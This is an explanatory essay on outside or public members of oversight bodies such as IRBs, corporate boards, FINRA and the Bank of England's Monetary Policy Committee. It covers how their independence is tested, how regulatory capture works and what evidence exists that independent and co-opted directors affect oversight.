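# Outside members of oversight bodies who are close to the institutions they oversee

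## What outside seats on oversight bodies are for

In the United States, a university or hospital that wants to run federally funded research on people must usually first submit the study to a research ethics committee called an institutional review board, or IRB. The board's members read the study plan and the consent form, weigh the risks to the volunteers, and approve the study, ask for changes or reject it. Many of them work for the institution whose research they review, so they know the science and the people but also have a conflict of interest. For this reason, federal rules require each board to include at least one member from outside the institution.

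Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020), a board must have at least five members, including at least one who has no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member affiliated with it. A separate clause requires at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific. People often confuse the two requirements, and according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, one person can fill both roles and sometimes does. The Food and Drug Administration has a parallel rule for clinical trials, in the eCFR's *Organization and Personnel*, and its minimum was still one as of June 2026. One outsider makes up 20 percent of a five-member board but only 5 percent of a twenty-member board, which the rule also allows. In 2003 the Institute of Medicine proposed reserving at least 25 percent of seats for unaffiliated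 members, according to a National Academies publication. The regulations are much stricter for research on prisoners. Under the eCFR's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, a majority of the board, excluding prisoner members, must have no association with the prison, and at least one member must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative.

An oversight body is a board, commission, committee or panel that makes rules for an institution or reviews its conduct. An institutional review board (IRB) is one example. The regulated side consists of the institutions that a body oversees and the people who work or speak for them. A professor on her own university's IRB is an insider. An outside member holds a seat that insiders may not fill, such as the IRB seat held by someone unaffiliated with the university. Other bodies use the words public, lay, external or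 independent for much the same thing.

Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have independent directors, who watch the managers on behalf of shareholders. State laws give members of the public seats on many licensing boards, which decide who may practise medicine or cut hair. Government agencies take advice from panels of scientists who work elsewhere. The *Bank of England Act* (1998) gives four of the nine votes on the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, to people appointed from outside the Bank by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. The terms fit this last case loosely, because the committee belongs to the Bank and makes policy for the whole economy. "Outside" here means outside the Bank's staff.

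| Outside seat | Oversight body | Source of the seat | What the member should be outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Board of a listed company | Stock exchange listing rules | The company's management |
| Public member | Occupational licensing board | The state law that creates the board | The licensed occupation |
| Nonaffiliated member | Institutional review board | Code of Federal Regulations, section 46.107 | The research institution |
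| External member | Monetary Policy Committee | *Bank of England Act 1998*, section 13 | The Bank's own staff |
| Outside scientist | Scientific advisory panel | The law or charter that creates the panel | The agency, and ideally the companies whose products it judges |

### Three jobs

Outside members are meant to judge impartially, bring knowledge or values that insiders lack, and make the body's decisions credible to the public. The rules for these bodies rarely rank the three purposes.

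The easiest purpose of outside seats to explain is impartial judgement. An insider who votes against a colleague's trial may lose her employer a grant, and she still has to work alongside the colleague. An outsider, at least in theory, faces neither problem. HM Treasury's *Candidate Brief* (2024), the job description for the Bank's external members, lists independence of thought among the requirements and states that members of the committee "do not represent particular groups or areas".

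The knowledge that outside members are meant to bring varies between bodies. For the Bank of England, HM Treasury wants people who learnt their economics elsewhere and can offer "thinking and expertise in addition to that gained inside the Bank". On an IRB, the knowledge can be much less technical. The Department of Energy's *Community IRB Member Resources* page suggests members such as former research subjects, patient advocates, teachers, nurses and retirees. There is some evidence that such people see risks differently. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which healthy people rated the risks of typical research higher than federal regulations would. The study cannot show who was right, but it does suggest that a board made up only of researchers could miss the disagreement.

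Outside members are also there to give the body credibility. Under the federal IRB rule, the experience and diversity of a board's members are meant to "promote respect for its advice and counsel". External members of the Monetary Policy Committee have to defend interest rate decisions in the media and before a committee of Parliament. Of the three jobs, this is the one a member can do without trying, because a respectable name may reassure the public even if the member never changes a decision.

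An oversight body can satisfy the public while doing little real supervision. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who would soon be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal. He also expected commissioners to adopt the railroads' view over time. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof that the railroads controlled the commission. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that the letter shows what a man with a stake in the matter predicted, and is not direct evidence of what the commissioners did.

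### Where the jobs conflict

The people who know an institution best often have the most ties to it, because knowledge and ties both tend to come from years of doing the work. A tie here means any link of appointment, friendship, outlook, money or employment between a member and the regulated side.

In *Community Member's Perspective* (2020), the retired scientist Brian Butcher describes serving on the IRB at Ochsner, a medical institution in Louisiana, as a community member representing the public. He had worked in research for more than fifty years, in fields from immunology to gene therapy, and had represented institutional scientists on IRBs for 25 of those years. He had worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina and had submitted proposals to its IRB. He took the seat after a talk with his own physician, who headed the board. Few community members are likely to be better able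 to read a difficult protocol, or to have more ties to the people whose protocols they review. Nothing in the account suggests that he went easy on anybody. He writes with care about consent forms that volunteers can understand, and about how a $50 payment that means nothing to a businessman may sway a struggling student.

His case is not isolated. Tumilty and colleagues, who reviewed 38 empirical studies of ethics boards, report a concern in the literature that institutions fill lay seats with people closely connected to the university, or with retired doctors and scientists. A nominal outside member is one who meets the formal definition but has ties likely to affect their judgement of the regulated side. Some institutions would struggle to find any other kind. *How to find non-affiliated IRB members* quotes a recruiter in Radford, a Virginia town where two universities are the biggest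 employers, as saying that most residents work at the university, have a spouse who does, or have children who graduated from it. Under the federal test, an employee's spouse does not count as an outside member, but a graduate's parent probably does.

British law sets a stricter test for knowledge than for conflicts of interest. Before appointing an external member to the Monetary Policy Committee, the Chancellor must "be satisfied" that the person has relevant knowledge or experience, but must only "consider whether" they have financial or other interests that could substantially affect their work on the committee. The Chancellor can therefore weigh a conflicting interest and still appoint the candidate, which isn't possible if the candidate lacks relevant knowledge or experience. The disqualifications that HM Treasury lists cover ministers, civil servants and members of the Bank's court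 of directors, but not bankers. The brief includes commercial banking and financial markets among the fields where a candidate may have gained senior experience. External members have a contract with the Bank, and its court sets their terms, which in 2024 included pay of £163,700 a year for about three days a week.

Impartiality can also clash with values. The University of Nevada, Reno's *IRB Committee Membership* policy gives nonaffiliated members the further task of representing the perspective of research participants. That is closer to advocacy than to neutral judgement, and a member who does it well may look partial to the researchers. There is nothing wrong with wanting an advocate on the board. But an institution that wants one should probably look for a different person than it would if it wanted a judge, and Tumilty and colleagues found little clarity about what lay and community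 members are meant to contribute at all. (How much external members of either kind influence decisions once they are seated is a separate matter.)

### Capture

The usual fear about a badly chosen oversight body is capture, a word people use for everything from bribery to a regulator they dislike. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that as a rule an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers still associate it with him.

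He argues that an industry can profit from the state's power to coerce people by winning subsidies, keeping out new rivals, hampering substitutes for its product or having prices fixed. In return, it gives political parties votes and resources. In his account, the rest of the community loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to make it worth learning about the policy, let alone fighting it, while industries with a lot at stake do make the effort.

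Stigler tested this on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were trying to hold off competition from trucks. Trucks threatened railroads mainly on short hauls, and states where the average rail haul was longer did allow heavier trucks. So did states with more trucks on farms and better roads. These variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks. His other test, on how early states licensed various occupations, was weaker. Over half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

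Stigler thought it a mistake to preach to commissioners or to the people who appoint them. To get a different commission, he argued, reformers would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". If he was right, putting an upright citizen in a public seat achieves little unless the incentives around the seat also change. Rules about pay and later jobs can change at least part of how members are rewarded.

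Carpenter and Moss think that Stigler's followers have found capture far too easily. Stigler held that we should infer a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it. But nearly every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners nearly always finds some. An industry may gain from a rule through coincidence or official error, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry.

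Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry, through its own "intent and action", repeatedly shifts the rules that govern it, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture must describe the public interest specifically enough that the description could be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss accept that this test will miss some real cases. Stigler's main example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think airline entry is probably the closest thing to a full demonstration of capture in American regulation, but they see reason to question the evidence even there.

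They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Weak capture gives reformers a reason to repair a body rather than abolish it.

A member of an oversight body can be biased without being captured. Suppose a member of a hospital's ethics board approves a risky trial because the surgeon who runs it is an old friend. The friendship has distorted the decision, but this is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the hospital or the surgeon set out to bring it about. A reformer who looks only for scheming by the regulated side will miss bias that nobody planned.

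### Conflicts of interest, recusal and cooling-off periods

A member has a conflict of interest when a private stake or loyalty could affect how they decide a matter before the body. This is narrower than having a tie to an institution. A retired professor may have a lasting tie to her old university but no conflict over most of the studies the body reviews. She would have a conflict if a study came from a company in which she owns shares.

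The standard response to a conflict of interest is recusal, a member's withdrawal from a decision in which they have an interest. Under the federal IRB rule, no member may take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give information that the board requests. The board can therefore still draw on the member's knowledge, but the member does not vote. This works well for a single project. It does much less about a tie to the institution as a whole, because a member whose friends run the hospital would have to withdraw from nearly everything.

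A cooling-off period restricts career moves by requiring a set time to pass between working for the regulated side and overseeing it, or the other way round. The Bank of England has a similar but milder rule. An external member's contract covers the fixed term and a three-month "quiet" period after it, during which the Bank's conflict-of-interest policy still binds the member.

All these devices treat a tie as a risk factor, meaning that it makes a biased decision more likely but doesn't prove that one has occurred. The two are easy to confuse. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They grant that capture seems plausible there, but compare the case to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his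 son a few days before the killing. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son but not nearly enough to convict him.

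## Independence on paper and independence in fact

Brian Butcher, a retired scientist, held the community seat on Ochsner's ethics board as an outsider. It is harder to say whether he was an outside member in name only, because nobody can tell from a CV how likely a tie is to affect someone's judgement.

A nominal outside member holds a seat closed to insiders and meets the eligibility rule for it, but has a tie to the regulated side strong enough that a sensible person would expect it, before she votes on anything, to change how she judges that side. She need not be aware of the effect, and nobody need have planned it. A record of tough votes would be evidence against the label, though weak evidence if the cases were easy.

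Whether someone fits the definition depends on the rule in force. Suppose a rule bars anyone the company employed in the last three years from serving as an independent director, and its former finance chief joins the board in that role four years after leaving. He may well be a nominal outside member. If the rule-makers extend the period to five years, he becomes ineligible, even though his loyalties are the same. If a body seats someone in breach of its own rule, she has been misclassified, and enforcing the rule fixes the problem. A nominal outside member meets the rule, so only a better rule or a better choice of member can keep him out.

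A member who openly represents the industry also has ties to it, but everyone can see them and discount what she says. The body's rules also usually limit how many such members may sit. A member who is an outsider only in name does not count toward that limit. If she votes with the industry, it gains a vote from a seat meant for the public.

A token member lacks influence. The only unaffiliated person on a twenty-member ethics board may be impartial and still lose every vote. A nominal outside member, who is independent only on paper, may chair the board. Capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, concerns the policy of a whole body, and an industry can capture an agency that has no outside seats.

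### Three ways to test independence

The best-known status test, a rule that decides independence from a fixed list of disqualifying facts, is in the New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual*. A director is not independent if, in the last three years, she worked for the company or a close relative was an executive there. She also fails if she or a close relative received more than $120,000 a year from the company, apart from directors' fees and pensions for past service. Other entries cover the company's auditors, and executives who sit on each other's pay committees. The last entry disqualifies her if her current employer's trade with the company exceeds $1 million or 2 percent of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater.

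A company can apply most of this with a questionnaire. The answers are hard to fudge, and a director knows in advance whether she qualifies. But the list leaves out friendship, gratitude and a shared employer. It also uses sharp cutoffs, so a consultant paid $119,000 passes and one paid $121,000 does not.

The exchange tries to fill the gaps by requiring the board to determine that each independent director has no "material relationship" with the company. Board members must therefore judge a colleague with whom they will continue to serve. The exchange's stated concern is also limited to independence from management, so it does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar by itself.

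A deeper difficulty with lists of disqualifying ties is that it is hard to say which ties would interfere with a job nobody has defined. Gutiérrez and Sáez (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Directors*, complain that lawmakers carefully define the conditions of independence but stay very vague about what independent directors are supposed to do. A large shareholding, for example, might make a director more eager to stop managers wasting money but less eager to stop the company overcharging its customers.

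A court can look at the whole relationship. The standard example is *In re Oracle*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2003. Shareholders of the software company Oracle had sued on its behalf, alleging that four of its directors, including its chief executive Larry Ellison, sold shares while they knew of bad results that were not yet public. The board assigned two newer directors to decide whether the company should pursue the case. Both were professors at Stanford University: Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Hector Garcia-Molina, a computer scientist. They investigated at length and recommended dropping the suit.

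Neither man had a financial stake in the outcome, and both had tenure. But one of the accused directors, Michael Boskin, was a Stanford economist who had taught Grundfest when Grundfest was a graduate student. Another, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford alumnus. He and a family foundation had given the university millions of dollars. Ellison had also given it money and had discussed giving more. The professors' report mentioned few of these links. The shareholders' lawyers found the rest in documents and testimony they obtained.

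The judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the suit because the professors had failed to prove their independence. He held that their Stanford ties were substantial enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether they could be impartial, though he did not find that they had acted in bad faith. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus", he wrote, meaning that people care about colleagues, institutions and standing as well as money.

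In 2004 Strine rejected the case against the directors on its merits, so the professors' recommendation had been defensible after all. The court had earlier examined only whether the professors were likely to be biased, not whether their recommendation was wrong. Also in 2004, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Beam v. Stewart*, a suit over the board of Martha Stewart's company, that friendship and a shared social circle were not enough to show that directors lacked independence. The shareholder had the burden of proof in that case, whereas the committee had it in *Oracle*. The result of a case-by-case inquiry can therefore depend on who has to prove what, and a director cannot be sure of it beforehand. Such an inquiry is also slow and expensive, and it can consider only the ties that somebody uncovers.

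Courts use another test for judges. In *Porter v Magill* (2001) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, asked whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" would see a real possibility of bias. An American federal judge must step aside when people might reasonably question her impartiality. This kind of test suits a body whose authority rests on public trust, since a decision that looks rigged damages that trust even if it was honest.

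The appearance of bias is an unreliable guide to actual bias. An observer can't object to a friendship she has never heard of, even if it sways a member's vote. She may also object to an embarrassing link that would not have changed anyone's vote, and a party that fears a strict member has good reason to publicize such a link. In a small field, where most competent people have worked together at some point, a severe observer could disqualify nearly all of them.

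### Delaware gives the list more weight

On 25 March 2025 Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Most of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law has effects far beyond the state. SB 21 deals with transactions in which a director, an executive or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest, such as a company's purchase of another business that its main shareholder owns. Approval by disinterested directors can protect such a deal from a lawsuit, so it matters a great deal who counts as disinterested.

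Under SB 21, if the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, a court must presume that she is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. If the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the criteria to her links with that shareholder. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or a material relationship. Nomination by the interested person does not, on its own, count against a director.

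The law also reversed part of a 2024 Delaware Supreme Court ruling about Match Group, the dating-app company. The court had held that when a company relies on a special committee to shield a deal with its controlling shareholder from stricter judicial review, every committee member must be independent. Under SB 21, approval by a majority of the committee's disinterested members is enough, even if one member is not independent.

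Supporters of the bill wanted predictability. Directors and their lawyers complained that even if directors followed the exchange's rules, a judge could rule years later that a holiday or a university link had disqualified them. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas, and other companies left or talked of leaving. Legislators also had a financial reason to listen, because Delaware earns a large share of its budget from incorporations.

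Critics, among them pension funds, shareholders' lawyers and many law professors, replied that the exchange wrote its criteria to decide who may serve on a board in general. A director can be independent enough for everyday business and still be the wrong person to judge a deal that will make her closest friend a billion dollars richer. The critics also worried about timing. Shareholders have to produce their particularized facts early in a case, usually before they can demand testimony, and SB 21 narrowed their right to inspect company records as well. *Oracle* shows why this matters, since the most telling Stanford ties emerged only during discovery. (The new law would not have governed that case directly, because the professors were reviewing a lawsuit over share sales and not approving a deal.)

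Both sides have money at stake, since shareholders' lawyers earn fees from these suits and corporate lawyers earn fees from clients who incorporate in Delaware. It therefore seems better to judge the arguments than the people making them. The supporters are right that *Oracle*-style inquiries are unpredictable. But the presumption makes shareholders, rather than companies, bear the consequences of mistakes in the exchange's list, without making the list any better at finding biased directors.

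A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the law under Delaware's constitution. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law, including its application to deals made before it passed. The case was about whether the legislature had the power to change the rules, so the court did not have to decide whether the exchange's criteria pick out independent people.

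### The "public" governors of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Its by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors.

The requirement grew out of a scandal in the 1990s, when academics worked out that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had colluded to keep their trading margins wide. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had failed to oversee the market properly and had let dealers unduly influence its regulatory work. The settlement required the NASD to give the public and other non-industry members substantial representation.

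FINRA's by-laws contain a status test that looks back only one year. Under *ARTICLE I DEFINITIONS*, a governor belongs to the industry if she is, or was in the past year, an officer, employee, controlling person or non-independent director of a broker or dealer. A public governor must be outside that group and must have "no material business relationship" with a broker, a dealer or a self-regulatory organization. The by-laws do not define that phrase. The last amendment listed took effect in July 2007.

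In November 2017, Andrew Stoltmann and Benjamin Edwards objected in *FINRA Governance Review* to five of FINRA's thirteen public governors and to one who had recently left. They wrote for the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in claims against brokers. Stoltmann was its president, and Edwards, a law professor, sat on its board.

The most prominent governor Stoltmann and Edwards criticized was William Heyman, FINRA's chairman. He had spent much of his career at securities firms and was chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers. The NASD first seated him as an industry governor, then reclassified him as "non-industry" and, from 2006, as "public", although he worked for Travelers throughout. He was also a director of a bank that owned a brokerage. Eileen Murray, another public governor, was co-chief executive of Bridgewater, the world's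 largest hedge fund. Two other public governors sat on the boards of Blackstone and Legg Mason respectively, asset managers that owned brokerage subsidiaries and relied on other brokers to sell some of their funds. Stoltmann and Edwards estimated that the Blackstone director held about $1.3 million of its shares and the Legg Mason director more than $500,000 of its shares.

Stoltmann and Edwards make two charges but do not separate them. The first is that FINRA broke its own by-laws, because a seat on the board of a brokerage's parent company is surely a material business relationship. They also accused Heyman of exceeding the limit of two three-year terms. If that is right, these governors were wrongly classified. The second charge is that the test is too weak even when FINRA follows it, so people with strong industry ties pass. This is the complaint about nominal outside members, and its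 best support comes from FINRA's own rules for the tribunals it runs to settle disputes between investors and brokers. Those rules would have barred Murray from serving as a *public* arbitrator because she worked for a hedge fund. If someone is too close to the industry to decide one customer's claim, it is hard to see why they should be considered independent enough to help set policy for all customers.

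Some of the other complaints are weaker. Stoltmann and Edwards object to governors who sit on too many other boards, which may leave them short of time but does not tie them to brokers. They infer sympathy from long careers and do not connect any of the six to a particular vote. Financial firms also do not all have the same interests. A hedge fund buys brokers' services and would like them cheaper, so Murray's employer might have agreed with small investors about fees. Legg Mason's reliance on brokers to sell its funds is more worrying, because rules that curbed brokers' commissions could have reduced its sales.

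FINRA did not defend the governors individually. In a statement printed in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* (2017), it said that it had asked for public comment on its governance that March and was considering PIABA's letter along with the others, and it called its appointment process "robust". According to an editorial by InvestmentNews (2017), a trade paper for financial advisers, FINRA's position was essentially that governors' affiliations had no bearing on whether they could represent the public objectively. The editorial called this the lamest of explanations and asked why FINRA had public governors at all if backgrounds did not matter. If the paraphrase is fair, I think the objection defeats that defence. A better defence would have been that public governors need to understand the industry and that some ties are too remote to matter.

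The critics had ties of their own. InvestmentNews acknowledged that PIABA's members earn their living from claims against brokers, but said that Edwards "presumably has no ax to grind", apparently without noticing the endnote that placed him on PIABA's board. These ties matter less for the critics' list of directorships and shareholdings, which anyone can check, than for their proposed remedy. Stoltmann and Edwards wanted FINRA to seek nominees from investor groups including PIABA, and their own list of candidates included a lawyer who had spent his career representing investors. He would not be a nominal outside member, since his ties are to investors rather than the industry, but he would still have an interest in some of the board's decisions, such as how investors may bring claims.

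In January 2026 FINRA described a board with twelve public seats, ten industry seats and one for its chief executive. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November 2026 to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. The smallest permitted board would have five public governors and seven from the industry, and the largest would have nine and ten. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflicts behind the 1996 order, and that the board could make better use of industry expertise. An open industry majority would make it clear who is in charge, but it would also remove the check that the public seats were meant to provide.

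### How much one vote can matter

A simple calculation shows how a single nominal outside member can change a board's decisions. Suppose a board of nine decides by simple majority, so that five votes pass a proposal. Three members are insiders who always approve. The other six are outsiders, each of whom mistakenly approves a bad proposal with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

The insiders supply three votes, so a bad proposal passes if at least two outsiders approve it. The chance that none does is 0.8⁶, or about 0.262. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.393. That leaves a chance of about 0.345 that the proposal passes.

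If one outsider always sides with the insiders, the bloc has four votes and needs only one more from the remaining five members. The probability that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, so the proposal passes 67 percent of the time. With two such outsiders, the bloc has five votes and the proposal always passes, even though outsiders officially hold two-thirds of the seats and four of them are independent.

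The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the chance that a bad proposal passes when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | No nominal members | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 67% | 100% |
| Six votes needed to pass | 10% | 26% | 59% |
| Nominal members approve half the time, independently | 34% | 47% | 59% |
| Genuine outsiders all make the same mistake together | 20% | 20% | 100% |

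The figures for a six-vote threshold also hold if the threshold stays at five but one of the three insiders votes against the proposal. A single dissenting insider can therefore undo much of the damage. In the last row, one nominal member makes no difference, because the genuine outsiders either all refuse or all approve. That row is an extreme case, but outsiders who read the same staff summary will often make the same mistake.

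The example also leaves out discussion. If the nominal member sways the other five slightly, so that each approves a bad proposal with probability 0.3, the proposal passes 83 percent of the time. She might instead warn them about a flaw that only someone close to the industry would spot.

If each genuine outsider approves a good proposal with probability 0.8, it passes more than 99 percent of the time without any help from a nominal member. But if the outsiders are so ill-informed or hostile that each approves good proposals only 20 percent of the time, a nominal member who sides with the insiders raises a good proposal's chance of passing from 34 to 67 percent. How much harm a nominal member does therefore depends partly on how good the other outsiders are.

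FINRA's board is close to the balance at which this matters. It has 23 seats, so a majority is twelve. If all ten industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors to reach a majority, or one if the chief executive joined them. The industry governors may rarely vote as a bloc, though, because they come from small, mid-size and large firms that often want different things.

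### Four hard cases

A *retired executive who owns no shares* in his old company passes the New York test after three years, even if he draws a pension from it. Selling his shares removed one tie, but he still has his friendships there and his pride in what he built. If the board is reviewing a factory he designed or a successor he trained, he is an outside member in name only. If it is reviewing a business the company entered after he left, he may be a well-informed outside member. Owning no shares is not clearly an advantage. A company board's job is to protect shareholders, so owning some might make him more attentive, while on a public regulator they would be an obvious conflict of interest.

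The *professor whose department the firm funds* also tends to pass. The New York rule does not treat gifts to a charity as business payments. A paid research contract does count, but the threshold is 2 percent of her employer's revenue, or $100 million a year at a university with revenue of $5 billion. It is more useful to ask how closely the money is tied to her own work. If it pays for her laboratory or her students, or if she raises funds for the department, she is a nominal outside member. If it paid for one lecture room in a department of eighty people, she probably is not. The *Oracle* professors failed to prove their independence because of ties to their university as a whole, but the burden of proof was on them, and they were investigating the donors themselves.

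A *patient advocate whose charity the firm funds* is harder to judge because she has two loyalties. Suppose she sits on a panel that reviews the firm's new drug. The firm wants the drug approved, and patients with few other options may badly want that too. If she votes yes, nobody else can tell which loyalty moved her, and she may not know herself. Her votes on price or safety warnings would be better evidence, because patients and the firm want different things there.

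The size of the grant also matters, and the New York rule is a poor guide on this point. A company must disclose gifts to a charity that one of its independent directors runs only when they exceed $1 million or 2 percent of the charity's revenue in a year, whichever is greater. A charity with an income of $2 million could therefore take $900,000 a year from the company, nearly half its budget, without the company even having to disclose it. The person running that charity would be a nominal outside member, but an unpaid volunteer at a large charity that gets 1 percent of its income from the firm would not.

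Whether an *employee of a rival firm* counts as an outsider can depend on what the body oversees. If it regulates the whole industry, she belongs to the regulated side and is an insider, even if she dislikes the firm under review. If a loose rule still lets her take a public seat, she is a nominal outside member. She may enjoy punishing a competitor, but she will hesitate to back a standard that her own employer would have to meet. If the body oversees only the one firm, she has no tie to it, and the definition does not cover her. She does have a conflict of interest, since her employer could benefit from decisions against the firm, and recusal is the better way to handle it.

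In all four cases, whether the member is independent depends on facts that no short list could cover, such as which product is under review and whose salary the grant pays. This is a reason to look beyond formal status, but it doesn't mean that status tests are useless.

### Does formal independence do anything?

The largest body of evidence comes from company boards. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 135 studies covering almost 80,000 firms in more than twenty countries. Its definition of misconduct ranged from accounting fraud and price-fixing to conduct that is legal but widely thought wrong. Firms with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. According to *Board independence protects firms from corporate misconduct* (2019), a summary from Lehigh University, where two of the researchers worked, the link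 was strongest for independence on the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its compliance with the law. That link held in every country studied. The links with the independence of the whole board and with separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive were weaker in countries where corruption is common.

An earlier paper, Velikonja's *The Political Economy of Board Independence* (2014), called the evidence that independent boards reduce wrongdoing inconclusive at best. Velikonja argued that investors and managers like independence rules because they are cheap and head off stricter regulation. She added that directors who serve shareholders may have little reason to stop misconduct that enriches shareholders, such as bribery or price-fixing. The pooled results weaken her claim that independence is ineffective, but they do not address her argument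 that it displaces stricter regulation. Even if independent boards bring a modest benefit, a legislature might have done better with a direct ban on the conduct that worried it.

The meta-analysis reports correlations, which could have other explanations. For example, honest managers may be more willing to appoint independent directors. Gutiérrez and Sáez raise a similar doubt about a study that linked independent boards to higher company value, since firms that need to raise money may add independent directors to look good. The link in the meta-analysis is also probably small. The Lehigh summary describes it as about twice as large as the link other researchers have found between board independence and company performance, but that link is very small, and Gutiérrez and Sáez found that studies of performance had conflicting results.

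The studies mostly had to rely on formal independence, because researchers working with thousands of firms can look up a director's job history far more easily than her friendships. Their "independent" directors must therefore include an unknown number who are independent only on paper. If those directors do less to prevent misconduct, as seems likely, directors who are independent in fact may have a stronger effect than the pooled figures suggest. The result for audit committees also fits Gutiérrez and Sáez's complaint about vague mandates, because an audit committee is one of the few places where an independent director is told fairly precisely what to look for.

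## Outside members chosen by the people they oversee

A public member with no money or friends in the industry may still be tied to it because the people she oversees appointed her and she needs their goodwill to keep her seat. Status tests mostly don't cover this kind of tie. The New York Stock Exchange's list of disqualifying ties, for instance, doesn't include being picked by the chief executive.

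The power to appoint can soften oversight in two ways. First, a chief executive can select people who already tend to side with management. Suppose 40 percent of the qualified candidates for a seat do, and he meets three at random and picks the friendliest. The chance that at least one of the three is sympathetic is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, so nearly four in five seats would go to sympathetic members, even if none of them had promised or owed him anything. Second, a member can become loyal after being appointed. She may feel grateful or want another term, and so vote more gently than she would have if someone else had appointed her.

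Loyalty and selection call for different remedies. A single term with no reappointment would weaken loyalty but not affect selection, while an independent appointing body could reduce both. Their effects should also differ after the person who made the appointment leaves. A director who is lenient by temperament will be lenient with the next chief executive too, whereas one who felt loyal to a particular person has less reason to be.

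### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call a director co-opted if she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They use this measure because researchers can't observe why a board nominated somebody, and chief executives usually have some say over nominees. A board's co-option score is the share of its directors who are co-opted, so a board of ten with four co-opted directors scores 0.4. The sample has about 18,000 yearly observations from 1996 to 2010, covering companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-size and small American companies. The average board scored 0.47, even though 69 percent of directors counted as independent.

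A board's most drastic power is to dismiss the chief executive. Companies rarely admit to a firing, so the study counts any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, which happened in about 2.5 percent of company-years. The measure is rough, since some chief executives leave before 60 for a better job and others are fired later. Poor share returns made a departure more likely. But where co-option was one standard deviation above its average (0.32 higher, or about three more seats on a board of ten), the link between returns and departures was almost two-thirds weaker, and it nearly vanished on fully co-opted boards.

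Chief executives' departures were less closely tied to poor performance when their boards were more co-opted, but this does not mean their jobs were safer in general. In years when a company's shares matched the market, chief executives whose boards were more co-opted were more likely to leave before 60.

Coles and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option went with about 7 percent more pay for the chief executive, or $345,000 a year. The chief executive's exposure to the share price stayed the same or fell slightly, so the higher pay does not seem to be fair compensation for taking on more risk. Spending on plant and equipment also rose with co-option, by about 3 percent. That result is harder to interpret, because a company may spend more for good reasons, and the link disappeared when the researchers compared companies within the same industry and year.

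About half of the independent directors had joined after the chief executive. The more of these directors a board had, the less closely chief executive dismissals tracked performance and the more the board paid the chief executive. Independent directors who were there first, and so had usually hired the chief executive, showed the opposite pattern on every measure. The overall share of independent directors, which exchanges and investors look at, explained very little. It stays at around 69 percent throughout a chief executive's tenure as newer directors gradually replace those who were there first, so a shareholder watching only that share would miss the change.

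To examine whether co-option causes weak oversight, Coles and colleagues compare each company mainly with itself over time, so a permanent feature such as a founding family cannot explain the results. They also test two other explanations. Chief executives may gain power the longer they stay, and recently appointed directors may be too inexperienced to push back. The results held after accounting for both.

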